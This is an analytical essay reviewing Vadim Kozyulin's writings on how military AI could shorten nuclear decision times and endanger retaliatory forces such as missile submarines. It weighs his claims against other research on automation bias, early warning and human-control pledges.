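# Vadim Kozyulin on AI, nuclear command and strategic stability

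## Who Kozyulin is and how he defines the danger

Vadim Kozyulin is a Russian specialist in arms control and military technology who has written since 2018 about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects relations between nuclear powers. Under nuclear deterrence, each nuclear power holds back from attack because it expects devastating retaliation. Kozyulin argues that military AI threatens deterrence mainly by leaving leaders too little time for a considered decision and by giving states new means and motives to seek superiority over their rivals. He writes briefly and often asserts more than he proves, so his claims need checking against his sources and other research.

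### Career and position

Kozyulin graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, and worked for the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry and for the newspaper *Moscow News*. His early subject was the arms trade. He represented the Kazakh arms exporter Kazspetsexport in Russia and wrote a dissertation on how military-technical cooperation affects stability in Central Asia. According to the PIR Center's *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he was on the center's staff from 1994 to 2021 and has been its consultant since. The center is a Moscow research institute that works on nonproliferation and international security. By 2019 he was directing its project on emerging technologies and global security. He also took part in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group active from 2017 to 2022.

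The PIR Center's profile *Vadim Kozyulin* lists his main post today as chief researcher at an institute of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The academy's work can be openly partisan. Its *Искусственный интеллект и геополитика* ("Artificial intelligence and geopolitics", July 2024), for instance, advises Russia to lead a coalition of like-minded states on data policy and to gain influence in the bodies that set AI standards.

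Kozyulin only partly follows the official line. On autonomous weapons he stays close to the ministry, which sees no grounds for a new treaty or a moratorium, and every weapon or sensor system he named in 2018 as a danger to strategic stability was American. But he has also criticised his own side. In 2019 he complained that Russians treat drone swarming as a technical task "with no focus on moral or philosophical dimensions", and in 2025 he listed sanctions, brain drain and growing dependence on Chinese equipment among the obstacles to Russian AI. Officials sound more confident. Reuters, in *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*, reported Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov's assurance that Russia's work on nuclear deterrence would protect it for decades, even in an age of AI competition. Kozyulin's position is a reason to be wary of his choice of cases and his account of who provoked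 whom, but a much weaker reason to dismiss his reasoning about warning times or first strikes, which applies to any nuclear power.

### The texts

Kozyulin made the argument in autumn 2018 in an article of roughly 2,000 words for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He was still on the PIR Center's staff at the time, although the council's website now lists his Diplomatic Academy post beside the article.

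In July 2019 Kozyulin completed "Militarization of AI", an eight-page discussion paper for a workshop at UN headquarters in New York. The United Nations published it in June 2020, alongside an American and a Chinese paper, in *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper has 46 endnotes and is the best documented of his texts on the subject. Later in 2019 he wrote a three-page note for the PIR Center, *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* (2019) ("Artificial intelligence in the military sphere"). There he made broader claims and introduced the idea of a "technological dictate" that pushes states to adopt new weapons.

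Two later texts update the argument. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Power Potential* (Kozyulin and Sidorova, 2025), a 12-page journal article, tries to quantify AI's contribution to military power and compares it with that of nuclear weapons. Kozyulin's fullest recent statement is *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military artificial intelligence"), a set of roughly 80 slides from his lecture at a PIR Center seminar on 2 April 2026. The slides compress his argument, and some contain little more than a list of programmes.

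### How nuclear deterrence works

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. The attacker may target the opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems to try to prevent retaliation, an approach called counterforce. A second strike is the retaliation. A state has second-strike capability if enough of its weapons and command systems would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. If both sides have this capability, neither can gain by striking first.

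The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had great confidence in this arrangement. *Waltzing into uncertainty* quotes his 1988 claim that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero". The article also names pressures that could undermine such confidence, including the larger number of nuclear rivals, emerging technologies and poor conditions for arms control.

Deterrence also depends on information. Satellites, radars and analysts provide early warning by detecting a missile attack and reporting it to leaders. Early warning is part of nuclear command and control, the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. In her introduction to the United Nations volume, the political scientist Jennifer Spindel writes that the weapons must always fire when a leader orders it and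 must never fire otherwise. These demands conflict because a system that responds readily to a real attack may also respond to a false alarm.

Leaders have little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm, since Spindel puts missile flight time at as little as eight minutes. A leader who trusts the country's forces to survive can wait until warheads land or the alarm turns out to be false, but one who doubts their survival has to decide while the missiles are still in the air, with only the warning system to go on. This connects the two strands of Kozyulin's argument, because anything that makes retaliatory forces look vulnerable also makes the time available for a decision more important.

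### The 1990 measure of stability

Kozyulin's measure of danger is strategic stability. As he puts it in 2018 and again in 2026, the Soviet Union and the United States defined this in June 1990 as a relation between two powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. He divides it into two parts:

- **Crisis stability:** even in a crisis, neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first.
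- **Arms race stability:** neither side has an incentive to build up its strategic forces sharply.

The distinction is useful because either can exist without the other. Two states may pile up weapons for years while each remains sure it can retaliate. They may also stop building weapons but still have forces so exposed that, in a crisis, each fears waiting.

The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), dated 1 June and reproduced by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, sets out aims for future talks but does not formally define strategic stability. The two governments agreed to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and bring offensive and defensive weapons into an appropriate relationship. The statement does not use the terms "crisis stability" and "arms race stability", which come from the vocabulary of arms control specialists.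 Kozyulin's definition is his own interpretation of these aims, though a fair one. He is not quite consistent, because his 2019 paper defines strategic stability as a whole in nearly the same words he had used in 2018 for crisis stability alone.

The practical measures in the statement show that the negotiators wanted fewer warheads on each missile and priority for weapons that are hard to destroy. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If that missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can use two to destroy ten, which is a strong temptation to strike first. If it carries only one, the attacker uses up more warheads than it destroys. Stability in this sense depends on what a first strike could achieve. AI can be tested the same way, by asking whether it makes a disarming attack more feasible or makes one seem so.

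Kozyulin could have found firmer support elsewhere in the document, in a passage he does not quote. The two governments also promised measures against nuclear war arising from "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough". He fears that hurried decisions could lead to accident or miscalculation, and that the arms race could lead to a technological breakthrough.

He acknowledges that the 1990 formula is limited to two countries and leaves out other arsenals. Later usage is looser. In the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000, Public Papers of the Presidents), the two presidents called the capability for deterrence a key aspect of stability. Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, use a broad definition, the absence of incentives for any kind of armed conflict between nuclear powers.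 Many more uses of AI would count as destabilising by that definition than by Kozyulin's.

### Three groups of threats

Kozyulin sorts the dangers of military AI into three groups: losing meaningful human control over weapons, damaging strategic stability, and handing command and intelligence work to machines.

The debate over meaningful human control is about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator. The questions are whether such weapons can obey the laws of war and who is responsible for unlawful killing. Kozyulin reported the critics' arguments at length in 2018. By 2026 he held that states cannot ban these weapons and that the weapons can comply with humanitarian law. In a lecture reported by the PIR Center (2026), he said that only humans are responsible for killing. States discuss these questions in a separate forum, the UN Convention on Certain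 Conventional Weapons, and the debate has little direct bearing on nuclear deterrence.

Kozyulin's idea of strategic stability covers anything that might tempt a state to strike first or build more weapons. He names precise low-yield nuclear bombs, hypersonic weapons, missile defence, spacecraft, and drones that hunt submarines. The risks he derived from these in 2018 include one country gaining global superiority, a new arms race, disregard for international law, and the spread of technology to non-state actors. Only the first two clearly bear on stability as he defines it.

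His evidence here is uneven. In 2018 he wrote that senior Pentagon strategists believed combat drones would replace nuclear weapons, but he gave no source. In the 2019 paper he makes a narrower claim, that advanced technologies, including robotics, can provide military dominance, and cites a 2014 speech by the US defence secretary Chuck Hagel. The 2019 version is more reliable because it has a source.

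He calls the remaining group "C3ISR outsourcing", meaning the transfer of command, control, communications, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance to AI. (His later texts have C4ISR, which adds computers.) He pairs it with "strategic time pressure", in Russian *strategicheskii tseitnot*, from the chess term for a player whose clock is running out. In 2018 he saw four risks:

- too little time for a meaningful decision;
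- insufficient human control of the situation;
- strategic choices that follow algorithms and not human logic;
- a lack of understanding between human and machine, since neural networks cannot explain their workings in human language.

He feared that people would end up with a single button, to approve what machines had decided.

Kozyulin's argument is less about nuclear weapons than its place in the debate would suggest. His standard examples are Maven, a Pentagon project that analyses drone footage; COMPASS, a programme for reading an opponent's intentions in conflicts short of war; and Diamond Shield, an air and missile defence system by Lockheed Martin. None of them controls nuclear forces. He comes closest to the nuclear case in two brief passages. In the 2019 note he remarked that no soldier or politician would admit to letting AI take strategic decisions, "for example, in early warning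 systems", and predicted that machines would probably acquire that role in time. In 2025 Kozyulin and Sidorova reported experts' concern that connecting AI to nuclear command would shorten the time for assessment and make the consequences of an error much worse. Neither passage explains how these changes would happen.

Other people have sometimes attributed views to Kozyulin that go beyond what he wrote. Spindel reports that all the contributors to the UN volume saw promise in AI for nuclear early warning. Kozyulin's paper doesn't say this, though he may have said so at the workshop. The paper mentions research in which air and missile defence became twice as effective when it worked with "early warning systems", but this looks like an error in the English for electronic warfare, or jamming, which has nothing to do with detecting a nuclear attack. The 2018 article uses the abbreviation "EW",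 and the Russian words in the 2026 slides mean electronic warfare.

In 2018 Kozyulin conceded that satellites and other sensors now report threats before they materialise, which ought to give leaders more time, but he does not develop this counterargument. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes the related argument that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

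### From 2018 to 2026

The framework has barely changed in eight years. The 2026 slides keep the same three groups, the same 1990 definition and the same American programmes. One slide still lists plans for Maven in 2018, while another records that it has since become a permanent Pentagon programme with a budget of $13 billion.

Kozyulin's slides now cover AI agents, which he describes as systems that can set goals, plan and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human control, and he points to Pentagon experiments with agents in battle management. He warns that large language models tailor their answers to the person asking. He also lists hallucinations (confident false output) and weak explainability as dangerous flaws in military use. Only hallucination is a new concern, because he had already raised the explainability problem in 2018. He does not apply any of these additions to nuclear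 command.

The weight he gives to AI has grown more noticeably. In the 2025 article, he and Sidorova scored each country's military power, doubled the score if the country has nuclear weapons, and multiplied the result by one plus an AI index that runs from zero to one. South Korea, with a base score of 32 and an AI index of 0.484, comes to about 47.5. North Korea starts at 20.5, doubles to 41 for its nuclear weapons, and reaches about 50.9 after the AI adjustment. This near-tie is less informative than it looks because the formula assumes that AI can matter as much as nuclear weapons. A perfect AI index doubles a country's power, just as having nuclear weapons does. Kozyulin and Sidorova also had no data on North Korean AI and set its index at half the South Korean figure. Of the index's eight components, only spending on military research is specifically military.

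Kozyulin seems to have changed his mind about the value of superiority, or at least his emphasis. In the 2019 note he argued that no state could now gain a technological lead great enough to make it secure, and that a return to 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, was very unlikely. In the 2026 slides he concludes that technologies are appearing which offer military dominance and even "strategic invulnerability". If so, the incentive to race would be far stronger than he allowed in 2019, and a rival would have good reason to fear for its ability to retaliate. He gives no evidence that any state is close to this. His conclusions on the subject in the slides also cover only arms race stability. He defines crisis stability, which bears most directly on whether anyone would fire first, but reaches no conclusion about it.

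## How AI could shorten the time for a nuclear decision

Kozyulin draws no conclusion about crisis stability, but the argument he calls strategic time pressure is directly relevant to it. He never sets out the whole argument in one place, so the steps below come from his 2018 article and his two 2019 texts.

1. AI collects and sorts information for a person who then decides. In 2019 Kozyulin thought military AI had got this far.
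2. AI drafts possible courses of action, and the person chooses among them.
3. Events speed up, which leaves less time to assess a threat and respond.
4. The person becomes the slow part of the process, or "a brake", as Kozyulin's 2019 note puts it.
5. The person's role shrinks to pressing one button to approve what machines have decided.
6. The decision itself passes to a machine.

The first two steps describe work that military staffs have always done. The argument depends much more on the third and the last, and Kozyulin says little about either. He attributes the loss of time to military technology in general, so faster missiles may matter as much as AI. He says only that technology "dictates" the last step. This claim is a prediction about what governments will want, since nothing technical forces a state to let a machine decide.

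Kozyulin's paper in the UN volume describes two ways the last step, handing decisions to AI, might happen. Leaders might do it deliberately, as a "necessary measure", because people are too slow. Or the handover might be "a purely technical unwitting one" that no general or politician approved. For example, if software ranks three responses and a commander has two minutes to choose, the commander still has the formal authority to decide but may in practice just follow the ranking. Kozyulin doesn't separate the two routes, although a government pledge can rule out only the deliberate one.

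### The evidence he offers

Maven is good evidence for the first step. According to Kozyulin's 2026 slides, analysts used to spend 80 per cent of their time just looking through images. By 2024 the project was passing a petabyte of information to American commands, ten times as much as in 2023. COMPASS belongs to the second step, because its software suggests "probing actions" to the operator and tracks how the opponent reacts. Diamond Shield illustrates how events speed up, since it is meant to process data from land, sea, air and space and distribute it to commanders at every level. None of the three shows a machine taking over a strategic decision.

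Kozyulin also cites a Russian example, the National Defense Operations Center, which opened in Moscow in 2014. It monitors world events and prepares recommendations automatically. In the UN paper, he moves directly from this center and its foreign counterparts to the growing temptation to let AI choose the response to a crisis. In the slides, he mostly admires the center's size, with 236 petabytes of storage against 12 at the Pentagon's equivalent.

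Kozyulin could have used a stronger American example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all its forces. AI is central to how the system interprets incoming data, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This connects AI-assisted analysis to the nuclear system much more directly than Maven does, but the strategy concerns the flow of information and doesn't transfer the authority to launch.

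For the last step, Kozyulin's main evidence is that someone in the United States had recently proposed an automatic system for using nuclear weapons, similar to the Soviet Perimeter system. He doesn't say who. Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, was a Cold War system for ensuring retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to most accounts, Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter contacted the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets to relay the order. Experts disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

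Perimeter is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because it didn't use machine learning and, on this account, people still had a part in the launch. It could even reduce time pressure, because leaders who trust such a system to retaliate if they are killed don't need to fire on an uncertain warning. The Pentagon took the opposite approach to the American proposal, promising in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use.

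A better argument for the last step, which Kozyulin does not make, is that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests this. If so, a state might want to automate even when its leaders have plenty of time.

Kozyulin's slides also mention trading robots, which take an average of three milliseconds to place an order and get confirmation. Some only alert a human trader, while others trade on their own. They show that people hand decisions to machines when speed is profitable. But saving a few milliseconds, which can decide who profits from a trade, makes no difference to retaliation against a missile that takes minutes to arrive. An exchange can also suspend trading when something goes wrong, but Spindel notes that war has no referee to call time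 out.

### How many minutes leaders have

*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) sets out an American timetable for responding to a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the booster about one minute after launch. Analysts then work out where the missile came from and what type it is, and by the fourth minute the warning teams must report how confident they are that North America is under threat. Radar confirms an intercontinental missile at about the tenth minute.

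The table below uses these figures for a rough illustration. It assumes a flight time of 30 minutes for a land-based missile and eight minutes, Spindel's minimum, for one fired from a nearby submarine. It also assumes three minutes for consultation and the same warning timetable for both missiles.

| Minutes (illustration only) | Land-based missile | Nearby submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 8 |
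| Detection | −1 | −1 |
| First assessment | −3 | −3 |
| Consultation | −3 | −3 |
| Left for the decision | 23 | 1 |

The real margin would be smaller, because the order still has to reach the forces in time for them to launch before the warheads land. A leader who waits for radar confirmation at minute ten before consulting anyone has 17 minutes left in the first case and none in the second, because the warhead has already arrived.

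Now suppose that AI cuts the first assessment from three minutes to one. The leader gains two minutes in both cases, which helps only slightly against the land-based missile but triples the time available against the submarine-launched one. AI does not make existing missiles fly faster, so Kozyulin's argument holds only if AI shortens the time for a decision in some other way.

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes one way AI could shorten the time for a nuclear decision. AI may speed up conventional war so much that a government fears losing the war, or its own leadership, before it can think properly about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the attacker's warheads land, or authorise commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that AI would have this effect, which is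 that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat.

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI point out that Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. An error that AI introduces is therefore more dangerous in Moscow or Washington, where leaders could act on it before anyone found the mistake. Kozyulin doesn't draw this distinction, although it would make his argument more precise.

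### Early warning and the Petrov case

The main argument against Kozyulin's view is that AI could give leaders more time. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a launch sooner, leaders could deliberate instead of making a snap judgement. Faster recognition might also reduce the pressure to strike pre-emptively after a false warning.

Spindel's introduction attributes this hope to Kozyulin too, but he is more pessimistic, at least in print. In his UN paper he warns that using AI to assess situations and respond to threats "would increase the risks of unintended military conflict". Spindel also says he warned that AI in nuclear early warning would push states into an arms race, but the passage she seems to have in mind is about air defence and early warning against combat drones, and it doesn't mention nuclear attack.

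Both sides can cite the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. The warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five was too few for a real attack and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

For Kozyulin, the case shows what a state would lose if its officers could only approve what a machine reported. Petrov asked what an enemy would plausibly do. SIPRI considers such questions a weak point of AI, which is better at making sense of data than at judging intentions or resolve. But the machine also caused the alarm, and a better system might have recognised the reflections or, as Spindel suggests, marked the five missiles as an anomaly for people to investigate.

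Such a system would be hard to build. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. A system trained this way could still fail on an unusual case like Petrov's in 1983, and its operators might by then have learned to trust it. Petrov's case is also weak evidence of how often people catch such errors, since it involved one officer on one night.

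### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz gives the example of the American Patriot air defence system, which in 2003 wrongly identified friendly aircraft as hostile. Its operators trusted the identification, which led to deaths from friendly fire.

Kozyulin never uses the term "automation bias", although the summary of the workshop for which he wrote his UN paper does. His 2026 slides list five risks for what he calls the human–machine tandem. Three of them (time, control and mutual understanding) come from his 2018 list. The two new ones are that the machine replaces the person and that the opponent makes an "asymmetric" response, turning to a quite different and possibly more dangerous weapon. None of the five is quite automation bias, which can affect people even when they have plenty of time.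 He comes closest to it elsewhere in the slides, where he says that AI gives us the explanation of its decisions that we want to hear.

Kozyulin's argument would be stronger if it included automation bias, which explains how approval could become a formality before anyone changes the rules. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid had not flagged, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

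Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in a security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and all could change their first answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. The finding is worrying for nuclear command if senior leaders know just enough about AI to be impressed by it.

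Members of the public who answer a survey differ greatly from officers in a warning center. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gets somewhat closer to those officers by comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had a more accurate view of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias, which is evidence against assuming that soldiers will simply do what an AI system recommends. But the study also warns that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed those procedures would show no bias, but the result could be just as bad. This resembles the unwitting handover that Kozyulin fears.

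### How the forecast looks in 2025 and 2026

Kozyulin's early steps have held up better than his last one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That finding depends heavily on what counts as AI. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) points out that nuclear command has used older, rule-based AI since the Cold War, and that it has little in common with the learning systems behind today's models.

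Shanahan, a retired American general who led Maven in its first years, is much more worried about indirect influence, which he calls "all but certain". Maven's image analysis or a language model's summary could feed into an intelligence assessment, and that assessment could shape the options put before a president, who might never learn that AI played a part. Kozyulin asserts that Maven matters for nuclear decisions without explaining why, and this indirect influence provides a reason. The risk also doesn't depend on speed, since a false picture built up over several weeks could mislead leaders even if they had days to decide.

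SIPRI similarly argues that systems that advise commanders raise the risk of escalation mainly by making it harder for people to exercise judgement, rather than by removing them. The reasoning behind a recommendation may be opaque, and even an officer who understands the system may lack the time to check the recommendation. SIPRI's argument supports Kozyulin's fourth and fifth steps but doesn't depend on the sixth.

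Horowitz is more doubtful about the whole sequence and stresses that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have strong reasons not to hand over a launch decision. He expects the outcome to depend largely on how confident a state is that its forces would survive an attack. A confident state has little reason to risk relying on AI. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, as might autocrats who doubt that their officers would obey a launch order. Kozyulin treats the handover as a general tendency of technology. Horowitz's account is more convincing because it explains why some states would resist.

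Russian writers have expressed both interest and caution. Another article published by the Russian International Affairs Council proposes using AI for threat assessment and damage prediction in early warning, partly so that it can "quickly develop an adequate response scenario". The article presents this, Kozyulin's second step applied to nuclear forces, as a benefit. Kozyulin's UN paper cites Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, who would use AI only to prepare initial information for a commander. Burenok thinks it is almost impossible to write algorithms that suit every combat scenario.

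The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) finds that the military authors who write about early warning and the international relations scholars who write about strategic stability overlap only occasionally. The two groups may pay little attention to each other's work, which may be why Kozyulin, one of the scholars, gives so little detail about nuclear command.

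Russian technology may also slow things down. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the Russian military's ratings of its own AI on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. Image and sound processing are at levels 6 to 9, but language processing, which an AI system would need to handle documents and support higher command, is only at levels 1 to 3. CSIS adds that Russian command systems use AI mainly to support human decisions. This evidence suggests that Russia is well along the first step but not very far along the second.

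### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, and Kozyulin's slides omit it from their long list of international initiatives on military AI. France, Britain and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, though Shanahan notes that their text does not mention AI. An American-led declaration on military AI originally contained a similar sentence, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

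According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised human control. Horowitz names France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia. However, Saltini found that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, stress human oversight, though she could not tell how far they mean the same thing by it. One government might mean that a person makes up their own mind, while another might be satisfied with Kozyulin's single button.

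Kozyulin expected leaders to deny giving strategic decisions to AI whether or not it was true, so their promises to keep AI out of these decisions would probably not reassure him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that every nuclear power would keep such promises. It cites the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

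Even a state that keeps its word would have blocked only the deliberate route. To guard against the unwitting one, Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to authorise decisions at critical points before any nuclear use. That would offer some protection against one person's misplaced trust in a machine, but each extra approval takes time, and a leader facing a missile from a nearby submarine has almost none.

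## Whether AI and hypersonic weapons endanger retaliatory forces

A leader with only minutes to decide can still wait if some of the country's nuclear weapons are sure to survive an attack. Kozyulin argues that their survival is becoming less certain. He expects autonomous craft to hunt missile submarines, and he expects non-nuclear weapons to take over strategic tasks. He also thinks hypersonic vehicles make nuclear conflict more likely. He devotes no more than a few sentences to each of these claims.

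### Autonomous craft and missile submarines

Most strategists regard ballistic missile submarines as the safest part of a nuclear arsenal because they are hard to find. In his chapter in the United Nations volume, Kozyulin predicts that uncrewed craft "could flood the oceans" to detect and follow ships and submarines. This would make missile submarines easier to find and cast doubt on their value as a deterrent. His only source for this is a 2019 article about AI in anti-submarine warfare on the news site Defense One.

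Kozyulin's main example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American surface ship. In his 2026 slides, he says it costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship and a fortieth as much to run. The slides also list a speed of 27 knots, a range of 19,000 km, an endurance of 90 days and swarms of 10 to 15. The ship could not sustain that speed for 90 days, because a range of 19,000 km allows an average of less than 5 knots over that time. Sea Hunter could therefore follow a slow submarine for almost a whole patrol, but it would run out of fuel within about three weeks if the submarine kept up 20 knots.

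Orca, an underwater craft made by Boeing, weighs about 50 tonnes and can stay out for 90 days. According to the slides, it completed acceptance trials in December 2023, and the US Navy ordered five of a planned nine for $274.4 million, or about $55 million each. But O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office found in July that Orca was around five years late. Orca must surface to run its diesel generators when its batteries are low, which makes it easier to detect.

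The third craft, the Israeli BlueWhale, is 10.9 metres long and can operate for 30 days. The German navy has tested it as a possible basis for a fleet of submarine-hunting drones. But its underwater speed is only 7 knots, so a nuclear-powered submarine could outrun it.

### Finding a submarine and following it

Kozyulin treats detecting and following a submarine as one task, although the two differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a navy loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, or 5 nautical miles an hour. After one hour, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. After 24 hours, it could be up to 120 nautical miles away, and the circle would cover π × 120², or about 45,000 square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the time, so after two days it would be four times as large as after one.

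If one craft could detect the submarine from 5 nautical miles away, it could watch the whole one-hour circle. Watching the whole 24-hour circle at once would take at least 576 craft, far more than Kozyulin's swarm of 10 to 15. A real search would need fewer because the craft would move. Detection ranges also vary greatly with the water and the submarine. Still, cheap autonomous ships are much better suited to following a submarine than to finding one.

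Sea Hunter's record is limited. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, expects AI to end the submarine's ability to hide. He writes that Sea Hunter has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods, but acknowledges that one craft can observe only a small patch of ocean. Tracking a submarine for a time does not show that Sea Hunter could have found it in the open ocean, and a nuclear-powered submarine can travel fast underwater for far longer than a diesel-electric one.

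A navy could avoid the search by starting to track each submarine as it leaves port. How well this works depends on geography. Stefanick (2025) argues that Russian and Chinese missile submarines, unlike American ones, can't rely on forcing an opponent into long searches of the open ocean. They stay closer to home, the Russian ones probably in the Barents and Kara Seas, the Sea of Okhotsk and waters near Kamchatka. There, Russia can threaten any forces hunting them with its own attack submarines, surface ships and aircraft. A slow robot ship would be an easy target. Kozyulin's worry is therefore more plausible for Russia's submarines than for America's, but only if the robot ships can survive in waters the Russian navy defends.

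### How detectable submarines are

The best recent evidence goes against Kozyulin. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only one that improves detection is AI that processes signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise without emitting sound. He calls even this improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

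The main obstacle to detecting submarines is physical, because software can pick a faint sound out of background noise but can't recover one that never reached the microphone. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) show that warming seas are shortening the range at which sonar can detect a submarine in most of the areas studied. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that water also limits the range, speed and communication of underwater drones. A network of drones is useful only if one that hears something can tell the others in time. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" for now.

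Others expect much faster change. In an article for City St George's, Stupples predicts that the submarine "will no longer move unseen", and Asia Times reports that he expects this by the mid-2030s. Navies are investing in AI-assisted detection. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) describes a £90 million British programme that combines autonomous underwater craft, new sensors and AI. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines at a multinational exercise in the Pacific. These programmes show that navies expect AI to help, which is consistent with both the modest improvement Sanchez expects and the much larger change Stupples predicts.

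DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes a Chinese study of an AI system with a reported submarine detection rate of 95 per cent, and raises the possibility that the claim is psychological warfare. Asia Times cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the British defence institute RUSI, who point out that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the sounds of particular submarines.

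Even a true detection rate of 95 per cent would not be enough for a first strike. If eight submarines are at sea and the chance of finding each is independent, the chance of finding all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. An attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one submarine, which could carry dozens of warheads. It would also have to destroy the others at almost the same time.

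Sanchez's forecast is most doubtful over the longer term. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerates research, new ways of finding submarines could arrive faster than navies can redesign their boats. This argument is better than Kozyulin's about a fleet of robot ships because it doesn't depend on any particular craft.

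### Disarming an opponent with few nuclear weapons or none

In 2018 Kozyulin wrote that states could use non-strategic weapons for strategic tasks. In the United Nations volume, he argues that if AI improves targeting and coordination, precise strikes without high-yield nuclear weapons could destroy key command and communication sites, including those that serve nuclear forces and monitor space. The country attacked might then be unable to order a launch even if its missiles survived.

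Kozyulin's example is the B61-12, a low-yield American nuclear bomb, and he only later extends the argument to other precision weapons. The B61-12 is also poorly suited to a surprise attack because an aircraft has to carry it through air defences to the target. His fear of strikes on command systems is much easier to defend. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025), a Moscow researcher on international security, also regards possible strikes on nuclear command systems, on the ground and in space, as the greatest threat where nuclear forces depend on satellites and computer networks, but adds that these systems are well protected.

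Kozyulin's 2018 article also mentions "left of launch" methods, which use cyber or electronic attack to disable missiles before they take off. He presents these methods as a new direction for missile defence but doesn't discuss their effect on a crisis. An attacker could rarely be certain in advance that the sabotage would work, which should discourage a first strike. But the defender can't be certain that its missiles still work, and may be tempted to launch them before finding out.

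Kozyulin says AI-based programs can also aid missile defence by connecting space sensors with command systems, which creates new opportunities to intercept ballistic missiles. He acknowledges that the Russian military has repeatedly said American defences do not threaten its nuclear forces, but he thinks doubts about this grow as the defences improve.

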